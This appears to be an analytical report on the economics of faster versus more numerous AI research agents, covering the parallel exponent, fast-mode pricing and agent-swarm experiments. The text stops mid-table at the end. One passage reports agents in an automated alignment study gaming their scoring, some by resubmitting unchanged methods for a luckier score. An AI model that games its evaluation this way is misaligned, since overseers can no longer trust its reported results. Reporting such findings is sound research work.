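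Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Hanson argues that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so a year of thought costs about the same whether it takes the em a year or an hour. He expects typical ems to run about a thousand times as fast as people, and managers to run faster than their subordinates.

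Language models are different because slow copies in a large batch share each read of the weights. Faster copies therefore cost more per token, and a company needs to know how much an extra copy is worth before it can judge whether to pay for speed.

### The parallel exponent

Economists have a simple way to describe the value of extra researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out a model in which technology advances at the rate

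rate of progress = constant × N^λ × (level of technology)^φ

N is the number of researchers and λ is the parallel exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many. Economists call this diminishing return "stepping on toes". In a patent race, for example, several firms run much the same research programme because each hopes to finish first. The other exponent, φ, describes whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find.

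Human researchers all think at about the same speed, so Jones's equation doesn't need a term for it. But a team that runs s times as fast does in one year what the same team would otherwise do in s years, if nothing outside the team holds it up. For AI agents, the formula is therefore:

research effort = s × N^λ

Making agents ten times as fast multiplies effort by 10, while running ten times as many agents multiplies it by only 3.2 if λ is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

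Forecasters disagree widely about λ. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses about 0.5 for coding work in its current model. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, used 0.7 in a 2023 model of AI progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that AI research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers, which implies a λ of 1. But it measures effort in equivalent human researchers, so diminishing returns could still apply when that effort turns into progress.

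Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) implies an exponent on labour of about 0.1 to 0.35 (own arithmetic). This isn't quite the same quantity as λ, because it also reflects that better or faster researchers help less if they have no more chips for experiments. If that shortage alone reduced the returns to effort to a power of 0.5, a λ of 0.5 would appear in Kwa's model as 0.25.

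### Why the estimates are weak

Kwa describes his inputs as basically educated guesses. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says data supports only some of the AI Futures Project's parameters and the rest are intuitive guesses. A figure of 0.4 also circulates among forecasters. One commenter used it as about the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed it came from studies of software engineering but didn't name any.

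Historical data can't easily settle the question because the effects of λ and φ are hard to separate. In Jones's model, the steady growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of the number of researchers times λ ÷ (1 − φ). If the number of researchers grows 4% a year and technology improves 2% a year, λ ÷ (1 − φ) is 0.5. That could mean there is no duplication and ideas get much harder to find (λ = 1, φ = −1), or that there is heavy duplication and they don't (λ = 0.5, φ = 0). Buying speed makes sense in only one of these cases (own arithmetic).

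λ also probably falls as a team grows. Under Amdahl's law with 95% parallel work, the first few agents behave as if λ were above 0.8. At 19 agents the effective λ is 0.5, and at 100 it is only 0.16 (own arithmetic). Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to constant exponents for a similar reason. With a constant λ, a company could make progress arbitrarily fast just by adding enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test several rounds of improvements.

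Trammell proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing and recombining their work. One example he gives is Anthropic's agent teams. Once a company has more copies than its tools can coordinate, λ is effectively zero and only speed helps. Better tools can coordinate more copies, but developing them also takes research. If they improve as quickly as the number of effective researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, AI progress may accelerate less than forecast, or may not keep accelerating. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how quickly the number of copies that tools can coordinate can grow.

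Forecasts of when AI will automate research are only modestly sensitive to the exponent λ. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's model delays full automation by five years with his best-guess settings, which otherwise give 2040, and by two years with aggressive ones. METR likewise finds that labour's share of research inputs has only a modest effect on the date, since both labour and computing power grow quickly. The choice between faster agents and more agents depends on λ much more directly.

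### When speed is worth its price

Suppose a company has a fixed budget for tokens. The number of copies, the serial speed and the price per token p(s) together determine what it spends:

N × s × p(s) = budget

Let the price per token rise as s^ε, so that 1% more speed raises the price by about ε%. The company can then afford a number of copies proportional to 1 ÷ s^(1+ε). One factor of s is there because a faster copy uses more tokens every second, and the rest because each token costs more. Putting this number into the formula for research effort gives:

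research effort ∝ s × s^(−λ(1+ε)) = s^(1 − λ(1+ε))

Effort rises with speed only if the exponent is positive, which means:

λ < 1 ÷ (1 + ε)

In Hanson's economy ε is 0, so speed is worth buying for any λ below 1. If the price per token rises in proportion to speed, ε is 1 and speed is worth buying only for λ below 0.5. Companies that own their chips can apply the same rule using cost per token, which is inversely proportional to the chips' throughput.

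The table applies the rule to two offers of fast mode and two trade-offs from earlier sections (own arithmetic).

| Change | Speed | Price or cost per token | Copies for the same money | ε | λ must be below | Effort at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode at its early-2026 price | × 2.5 | × 6 | ÷ 15 | 1.96 | 0.34 | × 0.65 |
| Fast mode at Anthropic's current price | × 2.5 | × 2 | ÷ 5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | × 1.12 |
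| AI 2027, from slowest to fastest arrangement | × 30 | × 14.7 | ÷ 440 | 0.79 | 0.56 | × 1.43 |
| SemiAnalysis' measured curve, 25 to 260 tokens a second | × 10.4 | × 29.5 | ÷ 307 | 1.45 | 0.41 | × 0.59 |

At the early-2026 price, a company that switched to fast mode had to give up 14 of every 15 copies. With λ at 0.5, the remaining copies would have supplied about a quarter of the original team's effort at normal speed, and running them 2.5 times as fast didn't make up for the loss. In Dean's AI 2027 forecast, the change cuts the number of copies much further, from 440,000 to 1,000, which divides effort by about 21, the square root of 440. But the remaining agents are thirty times as fast, so effort rises.

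All four changes are worth making if λ is 0.3, but none are if it is 0.7. The forecasters' estimates cover this range, so we can't use the formula to decide these cases until someone measures λ more precisely.

The result for AI 2027 also depends on Dean's assumption that links between chips cause no delay. If one-microsecond delays slowed his fastest agents to 575 tokens a second, the threshold would drop to 0.42. At λ = 0.5, the change to faster agents would then reduce effort to about 0.61 times its original level (own arithmetic). The gain from current fast modes is uncertain because providers advertise "up to" 2.5 times the speed. A customer who gets only twice the speed for twice the price breaks even at λ = 0.5.

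### The best point on a curved frontier

A single value of ε describes the average price of speed between two points. On a real speed-cost frontier, ε is small at first and grows as speed rises. A company should therefore keep buying speed until ε reaches the value at which the next bit is no longer worth it:

ε = 1 ÷ λ − 1

With λ at 0.5, it should stop increasing speed when another 1% raises the cost per token by 1%. That threshold is about 2.3% with λ at 0.3 and about 0.4% with λ at 0.7.

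In Dean's forecast, the trade-off between speed and number of copies varies across the range, which an average would hide. His early-2027 arrangement runs 75,000 copies per 1,000 chips at 230 tokens a second. This is five times as fast as the slowest arrangement and costs only 15% more per token, so it is worthwhile for any λ below 0.92. Moving from there to the fastest arrangement is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.41. At λ = 0.5, the middle arrangement yields 2.1 times the effort of the slowest, while the fastest yields 1.4 times (own arithmetic). Dean labels his forecast naive speculation, but his choice of a middle point is better supported than that suggests. He expects companies to favour speed somewhat more in 2028, partly because adding copies will bring diminishing returns and partly because new hardware will be ready.

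The simplified frontier for Llama 3 70B on H100s leads to a similar result. The table shows research effort for a fixed number of chips, relative to running each model instance on two chips (own arithmetic).

| H100s per instance | Tokens a second, per copy | Effort at λ = 0.3 | Effort at λ = 0.5 | Effort at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 154 | 2.17 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 219 | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.09 |
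| 26 | 235 | 2.32 | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 194 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The best speed in the table falls only from 219 to 154 tokens a second as λ goes from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that chose 8 chips when it should have chosen 16, or the reverse, would lose about 13% of its research effort. Choosing one of the extremes would lose much more. Since the simplified frontier understates how many agents a company gives up to reach high speeds, the best speeds are probably a little lower than those in the table.

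When memory reading is the only limit and the number of chips per instance is fixed, a simple rule gives the best batch size. If an instance serves b copies, with caches of c bytes each and weights of W bytes, research effort is proportional to b^λ ÷ (W + b × c). This is highest when the caches' share of all the bytes read equals λ. In Dean's early-2027 arrangement, caches make up 60% of the bytes, so his batch of 300 is ideal if λ is 0.6. If λ is 0.5, the ideal is 200 copies per instance at 288 tokens a second, but that would raise effort by only about 2% (own arithmetic).

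### The slow corporations

An argument by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approaches the value of speed from the other direction, by asking how much a company would lose if its staff had less time. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
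| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | all at the median of a frontier AI company | the usual mix after rapid hiring | all on a level with the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Computing power over the whole period | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a future frontier company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its agents work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole output in at most a tenth of its year. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should beat NormalCorp by at least a similar factor, and his best guess is a factor of about 20.

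The companies' sizes take into account that λ falls as the workforce grows. They imply a λ of roughly 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. By the effort formula, each step up multiplies labour by about the same amount, 154 times from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 162 times from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Of the 162, speed contributes a factor of 50 and the larger workforce only 3.2 (own arithmetic). Greenblatt estimates that the resulting progress is much lower, at 20 times, because all three companies have the same total computing power.

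The example also assumes that one researcher at 50 times human speed needs about 10 H100s, exactly 50 times as many as one at normal speed. AutomatedCorp could therefore run 10 million agents at human speed on the same chips, but at λ = 0.3 they would provide only 10 times NormalCorp's labour, compared with 162 times for the fast agents (own arithmetic). Greenblatt and Lifland say the assumption about H100s ignores the savings from running agents slowly. On real chips, the slow agents would do somewhat better than this calculation suggests.

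The factor of 50 includes more than token speed. About a factor of 3 comes from working around the clock, so the agents would have to think at most about 17 times as fast as people (own arithmetic). Some of the remaining factor comes from sharing information better and leaving easy tasks to weaker models.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why slowing down might hurt more than speeding up helps. A wheat farmer who loses nearly all his water loses most of the harvest, but a hundred times more water than usual hardly adds to it. They doubt that AI research is in the same position, because its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in twelve years and the increases still helped. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To them, a company like NormalCorp would seem amazingly fast, so people shouldn't assume that the benefits of speed happen to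 run out at human speed.

One reply under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher and a week to use them. Today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips, so SlowCorp would fail partly because it had no time to adapt, whereas AutomatedCorp would have plenty. A fair comparison needs a SlowCorp that had always worked under these limits, and the commenter found it impossible to guess how well such a company would do. This seems to be the strongest objection, because without a clear intuition about SlowCorp we have none to apply to AutomatedCorp.

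Another commenter thinks the relevant limit is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which hasn't grown with total computing power. Greenblatt answers that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run more experiments close to their size. It could lose about four years' worth of algorithmic progress that way, which he considers bearable. The commenter doubts that developers could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models as weak as GPT-2.

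A reply about parallel work predicts that 1,000 research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and expects a speed-up nearer 10 than 20. But the response notes that even with a λ of 0.4, the 50-fold larger workforce would be worth a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the agents' actual 50-fold speed. Even if the doubts about parallel work are correct, AutomatedCorp therefore loses only a small part of its advantage.

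A more damaging reply to the effort formula is that faster agents mainly get more time to think between experiments. The commenter suspects that extra thinking about experiment design soon stops helping. If so, effort would rise less than proportionally with s. With speed raised to a power σ, the threshold becomes σ ÷ (1 + ε), so at σ = 0.7 the current fast mode would be worth using only if λ were below 0.40 instead of 0.57 (own arithmetic). How much the value of speed falls depends on how long agents wait for experiments.

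The three companies differ in speed, number and ability at once, so we can't work out λ from the argument even if every step is correct. The argument gives a reason to expect large gains from fast automated research, but it doesn't show whether 1,000 fast agents would do better than 100,000 slow ones.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares copies of the same model, but a company can also gain speed by using a smaller model. At Epoch AI's compromise between speed and cost, Llama 3 70B is 1.75 times as fast as Llama 3.1 405B and costs about a fifth as much per token. At λ = 0.5, the same money buys 2.9 times as much effort from the smaller model, so the larger one is better only if it makes each researcher more than 2.9 times as productive (own arithmetic). Forecasters disagree about how much ability matters. In the AI Futures Project's model, researchers at the 99.9th percentile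 have 3.7 times the median "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If the higher estimate is closer to the truth, the best available model will usually be worth running even if it is slow.

Estimates of λ based on people may be too low for copies of one model. A new human colleague needs months to learn a project, but a new copy can start with the same weights and text as an experienced one. Trammell adds that copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

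But identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy solves a problem half the time and their failures are independent, ten copies all fail on only about one problem in a thousand. If they share a blind spot that covers 30% of the problems, at least 30% remain unsolved however many copies try (own arithmetic). Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared mistakes lower λ, but they are a reason to run several different models or train copies to differ, not to run copies faster, because a faster copy has the same blind spot. Trammell expects AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones. Tests of agent teams are starting to show how much sharing and duplication matter in practice.

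Deadlines can make speed valuable even when λ is high. If a project contains a chain of reasoning 100 million tokens long, agents need at least 23 days for it at 50 tokens a second and about nine at 125 (own arithmetic). A company that needs the answer within two weeks has to use the faster agents, even if that means running fewer of them, while one that can wait a month may not.

Agents also don't all need to run at the same speed. A company can use fast mode for the longest chain of dependent steps and standard speed for everything else. If that chain uses a tenth of a project's tokens and determines how long the project takes, fast mode at twice the price raises the token bill by 10% and could shorten the project by as much as 60%. At the old sixfold price, the bill would rise by 50% (own arithmetic). However, someone has to know in advance which steps the others will wait for, which is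 often hard in research.

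## What experiments show about running many agents at once

A company can put a hundred copies of a model to work in three ways. All of them can attempt the same problem separately, and the company keeps the best result. This requires a checker, such as a test suite or a program that verifies proofs, to tell good results from bad ones. The copies can instead divide one large problem among themselves, if it has parts they can finish without waiting for one another. Or each copy can work on an unrelated problem, which only requires enough problems worth solving.

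On unrelated problems, a hundred agents finish about a hundred times as many as one agent. The parallel exponent λ would be 1 if all the problems were equally valuable, but a sensible company starts with the most valuable ones, so additional agents add less value. In most experiments, agents either make separate attempts at the same problem or split one problem between them, and adding agents is then much less certain to help.

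### The mathematics of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time. Researchers call the measured share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts "pass@k".

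The formula overstates the gain if p is an average over many problems, because a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again for the same reason. Suppose a model solves half of the problems on its first attempt. The gain from more attempts depends on how its chance of success varies between problems, which one attempt per problem can't show. If the chance is 50% on every problem, ten attempts solve nearly all of them. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the share left unsolved after k attempts is 1 ÷ (k + 1), or 9% after ten. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, ten attempts leave 50% unsolved (own arithmetic).

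### What longer attempts add

A company can also give one attempt more tokens. In a 2026 paper for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues compared both uses of tokens. They say their results are broadly consistent with 2024 work by Brown and colleagues and by Snell and colleagues on repeated attempts.

The main experiment used six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times. In half of the attempts, it received feedback after each answer on whether the answer was right. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the software ended an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. When the text passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the older part. The budgets below count both input and output, and the last column is this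 report's own calculation.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
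| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the tested one. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models tested on a set of hacking tasks. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones.

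Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting further answers raised success by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and by 9 points when they weren't. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this and related work, suggests extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, as in code and mathematics.

Newer models also get more out of a large token budget, mainly because they can solve harder tasks more reliably. AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

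The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a person would need. An hour of human work takes millions of tokens and a week takes billions. If one token in 200 is output, as in recorded coding sessions, a billion tokens include about 5 million output tokens. Writing them at 50 tokens a second takes about 28 hours (own arithmetic).

### Ten short attempts or one long one

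A copy that runs ten times as fast can write as much in an hour as ten ordinary copies. Comparing one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long is therefore close to a direct test of λ. If the ten copies do as well as the fast one, λ is 1 for a team of ten. McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison at equal total budgets. The table shows the share of tasks solved at the largest budget and the total budget above which ten short attempts did better than one long one.

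| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten are better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

The independence formula greatly overestimated the gain from repeated attempts on FrontierMath. One attempt with 1 million tokens solved about 51% of the problems on average. If failures were independent, ten such attempts would together solve 99.9%, but they solved only 65% (own arithmetic). Most of the problems that a single attempt failed to solve therefore remained unsolved after all ten.

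At the largest budgets, ten short attempts beat one long one on all five benchmarks, but they probably used more tokens in total, because a long attempt often left much of its budget unused. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath attempts and 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A fast copy could use the leftover tokens to start again from scratch, and should then do about as well as ten slow copies. The results are therefore consistent with a λ of about 1 for these tasks. If that is right, it makes no sense to pay for speed on them, since slow copies are cheaper per token.

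Two other results favour speed. First, one long attempt did better at smaller budgets on the three benchmarks where agents work with tools. On FrontierMath, when ten attempts shared less than about 9 million tokens, each had too few tokens to get far enough. Second, the newest models gained least from separate attempts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short attempts than with one long one. The sample contained twelve problems, so this is only suggestive, but it fits with newer models making better use of long attempts.

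The scores are also what a perfect checker would give, because they count a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This happened often on HealthBench. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks but didn't change the comparison between short and long attempts. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best of several answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. For research without a reliable test, the gain from separate attempts would be smaller.

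Separate short attempts also can't replace a long one when the project is too big to finish in a short attempt. In that case, splitting the tokens among ten copies helps only if the project can be divided into parts.

### Dividing one problem among agents

Searching for information is easy to divide among agents. In 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent gives parts of a question to subagents. According to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, three to five subagents search in parallel, the lead agent combines their findings, and a separate step adds citations. Each subagent has its own context window, so together they can read more than would fit in one agent's.

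*Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale* reports that a team with a Claude Opus 4 lead and Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One typical task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with 4 times for a single agent, so it used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent (own arithmetic). On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

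The system reportedly cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Five subagents can't make a search ten times faster just by sharing the work, so some of the saving must come from something else, perhaps running several tools at once. But even a fivefold gain for four times the tokens would compare well with current fast modes, which offer at most 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. For broad searches, a company that wants answers sooner should probably add agents before it pays for faster ones. Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating with each other in real time.

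Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. They gave single agents and teams of up to four the same total number of reasoning rounds, along with identical tools and instructions. Across nine models and six benchmarks, they tested four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose results the software simply joined together
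- centralised teams, in which a coordinator assigned and checked the work
- decentralised teams, in which all agents discussed the problem with each other
- hybrid teams, with a coordinator and some direct discussion

The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
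|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The steps in PlanCraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. This used up the team's budget without helping to make the wall.

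Independent agents did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37.0% compared with 46.6% for single agents. Nothing compared their answers or chose between them, so this is roughly how well repeated attempts work without a checker. The other teams had more chances to catch mistakes but needed more coordination. Overhead relative to a single agent was 58% for independent teams, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids.

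Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This isn't a firm rule, since decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on WorkBench, where the single agent already had a high success rate. If the pattern holds for newer models, teams will become less useful for any given task as single agents improve. But the companies will also give agents harder tasks, so they may not use fewer teams. The study used models from 2025. It included only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the small differences on those two benchmarks are unreliable.

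### Larger swarms

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to lead a team of agents. Its *Kimi K2.5* describes a "swarm" of up to 100 subagents that make up to 1,500 tool calls and finish a task up to 4.5 times as fast as one agent. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* explains that Moonshot trained only the lead agent to divide the work and left the subagents unchanged.

If 100 subagents are needed for the 4.5-fold gain, the effective λ is 0.33. Amdahl's law then implies that about 21% of the work is serial, and that tripling the swarm to 300 would raise the speed-up only to 4.6 (own arithmetic). Consistent with this, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* still gives a speed-up of 4.5 for Kimi K2.6, which was released in April 2026 and can use 300 subagents. These are a vendor's best-case figures, and the largest swarm may not have produced the largest speed-up, so this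 estimate of λ is rough.

*SwarmBench* (August 2026) also found that the number of active agents is a poor guide to the time saved. It measures how many subagents run at once on average, and how much longer the same work would take if the subagents ran one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model tested, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Repeated work and unnecessary waiting limited the gains.

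Coordination also uses more tokens as teams grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Total token use increased with team size, but the number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. A company with a fixed token budget would therefore have to give up more than one agent's worth of other work for each agent it added beyond about eight.

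### Agents that do research

*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a physics experiment in which swarms of different sizes searched for models of materials that would make an unusual state of matter more stable. Agents in a swarm could read each other's findings. For comparison, two isolated agents worked on the same problem. The table shows each swarm's best well-supported result on two problems, where 1 means it found none, and the median number of evaluations charged to each agent.

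| Agents in swarm | Best result, problem 1 | Best result, problem 2 | Evaluations per agent, problem 1 | Evaluations per agent, problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.06 | 16.29 | 235 | 203 |
| 18 | 10.56 | 15.62 | 69 | 98 |
| 48 | 10.76 | 16.05 | 52 | 49 |

On the first problem, the swarm of 18 agents did better than the swarm of 5 with about the same total evaluations, roughly 1,200 (my calculation from the medians). Agents in the swarm of 18 were typically active for 2 hours, compared with 8.4 hours in the swarm of 5. Going from 18 to 48 agents doubled the evaluations but barely improved the result. On the second problem, 5 agents did as well as 48. Chance may explain some of this, since another 18-agent run on the first problem, which the paper marks separately, reached only 4.39.

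The swarms beat the isolated agents, which the paper attributes to swarm members searching more broadly, combining ideas and building on each other's findings. But each isolated agent had the same quota as one swarm member, so a swarm had far more resources in total. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a swarm would beat one much faster agent.

AI agents have also done AI research in parallel. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct faults in small language models, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and tested it with about 30 minutes of training on one H200. It then posted the code and score to a forum the other agents could read. The agents worked for 48 hours, or less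 if the scores stopped improving.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes, averaged over several benchmarks. Removing the forum lowered the score for sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, which suggests that five agents that share results achieve more than five that work alone. But each figure comes from a single run. In a similar test of the literature review, the full setup scored 29.4% instead of 23.3%, a difference about as large as the apparent effect of the forum.

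Even with a forum, the agents often tried similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95% belonged to one family. This looks like the duplication that lowers λ, but it isn't clear that it did harm. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of methods and the results, and starting the five agents with different ideas supplied by human researchers didn't help. The agents may have repeated each other because the technique was good, and small changes to a good method can still be worth testing.

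After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each costs about $128, not counting the chips that trained the models, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs up to $1,200 (own arithmetic). But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

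The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it was (own calculation, with an assumed noise level). The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Running more attempts in parallel inflates the best score further unless the checker also improves. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the top methods on a benchmark the agents never saw, where the methods beat the untrained models for all ten faults.

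Many research questions have no such test. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic and told them to make useful progress without stopping. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific errors in the work they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take months. Doubling such a swarm would mostly add to the work awaiting review, except for results that a computer can verify. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which everyone trusts the results because neither people nor agents notice systematic errors. Adding more copies of the same model may not help if they all miss the same mistakes.

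### What this means for the parallel exponent

In the experiments, λ ranges from about 1 for ten attempts at some checkable tasks to almost 0 for adding agents to an already large swarm. But a company can run many projects at once with a small team on each, so λ also depends on how many separate projects are worth doing.

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents and every project divides as well as Moonshot's figures suggest. With 100 projects, each gets 100 agents and runs 4.5 times as fast as with one, so the company gets 450 times as much done as a single agent, for an average λ of 0.66. With 1,000 projects and ten agents on each, it gets about 3,400 times as much done, for an average λ of 0.88. But the average is a misleading guide to what the company should buy next. If it had only 100 worthwhile projects, tripling the workforce would add about 2%, while tripling every agent's speed could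 triple progress if nothing else limited the projects (own arithmetic).

Short benchmark tasks could overstate λ because they can't show how many worthwhile projects an AI company would have, or how quickly the value of those projects would fall. They also start with a problem someone else chose and usually end with an automatic test, whereas in research, agents may choose the same unpromising direction or produce results that nobody can check.

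The experiments could also understate the benefit of running many agents. A team can't divide up a three-step task in Minecraft, while a research programme that lasts months may have thousands of separable parts. Most of the tests used agents that developers hadn't trained to work together. Results from 4, 48 or 100 agents are also weak evidence about the 300,000 in Dean's forecast. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out either end of the range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the choice between faster agents and more agents depends on where in that range the true value lies.

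A better test would give the same long research project to teams of several sizes and run each team at two speeds. The physics experiment already varied the number of agents. Repeating it several times, with some teams in fast mode and the same token budget for all, would show how many extra agents it takes to match a given increase in speed.

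## What fast agents still wait for

Faster writing shortens only the part of a job that an agent spends writing. The rest of the time, the agent waits for tools, experiments or people. Amdahl's law applies to these waits too. If an agent spends a share f of its time thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours and the agent thinks for eight of them, so f is 0.8. If the agent thinks 50 times faster, the eight hours shrink to about ten minutes, but the two hours of waiting remain, so it finishes the job 4.6 times faster. If thinking took up only half of the original ten hours, the same speedup would make the job 2.0 times faster.

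The last column of the table applies this to a fast mode that runs at 2.5 times the speed for twice the price per token, and shows how low the parallel exponent λ must be for the faster agents to be worth more than the copies they replace (own arithmetic).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2.5 times faster | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Upper limit | Fast mode pays if λ is below |
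|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.3 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 | 0.55 |
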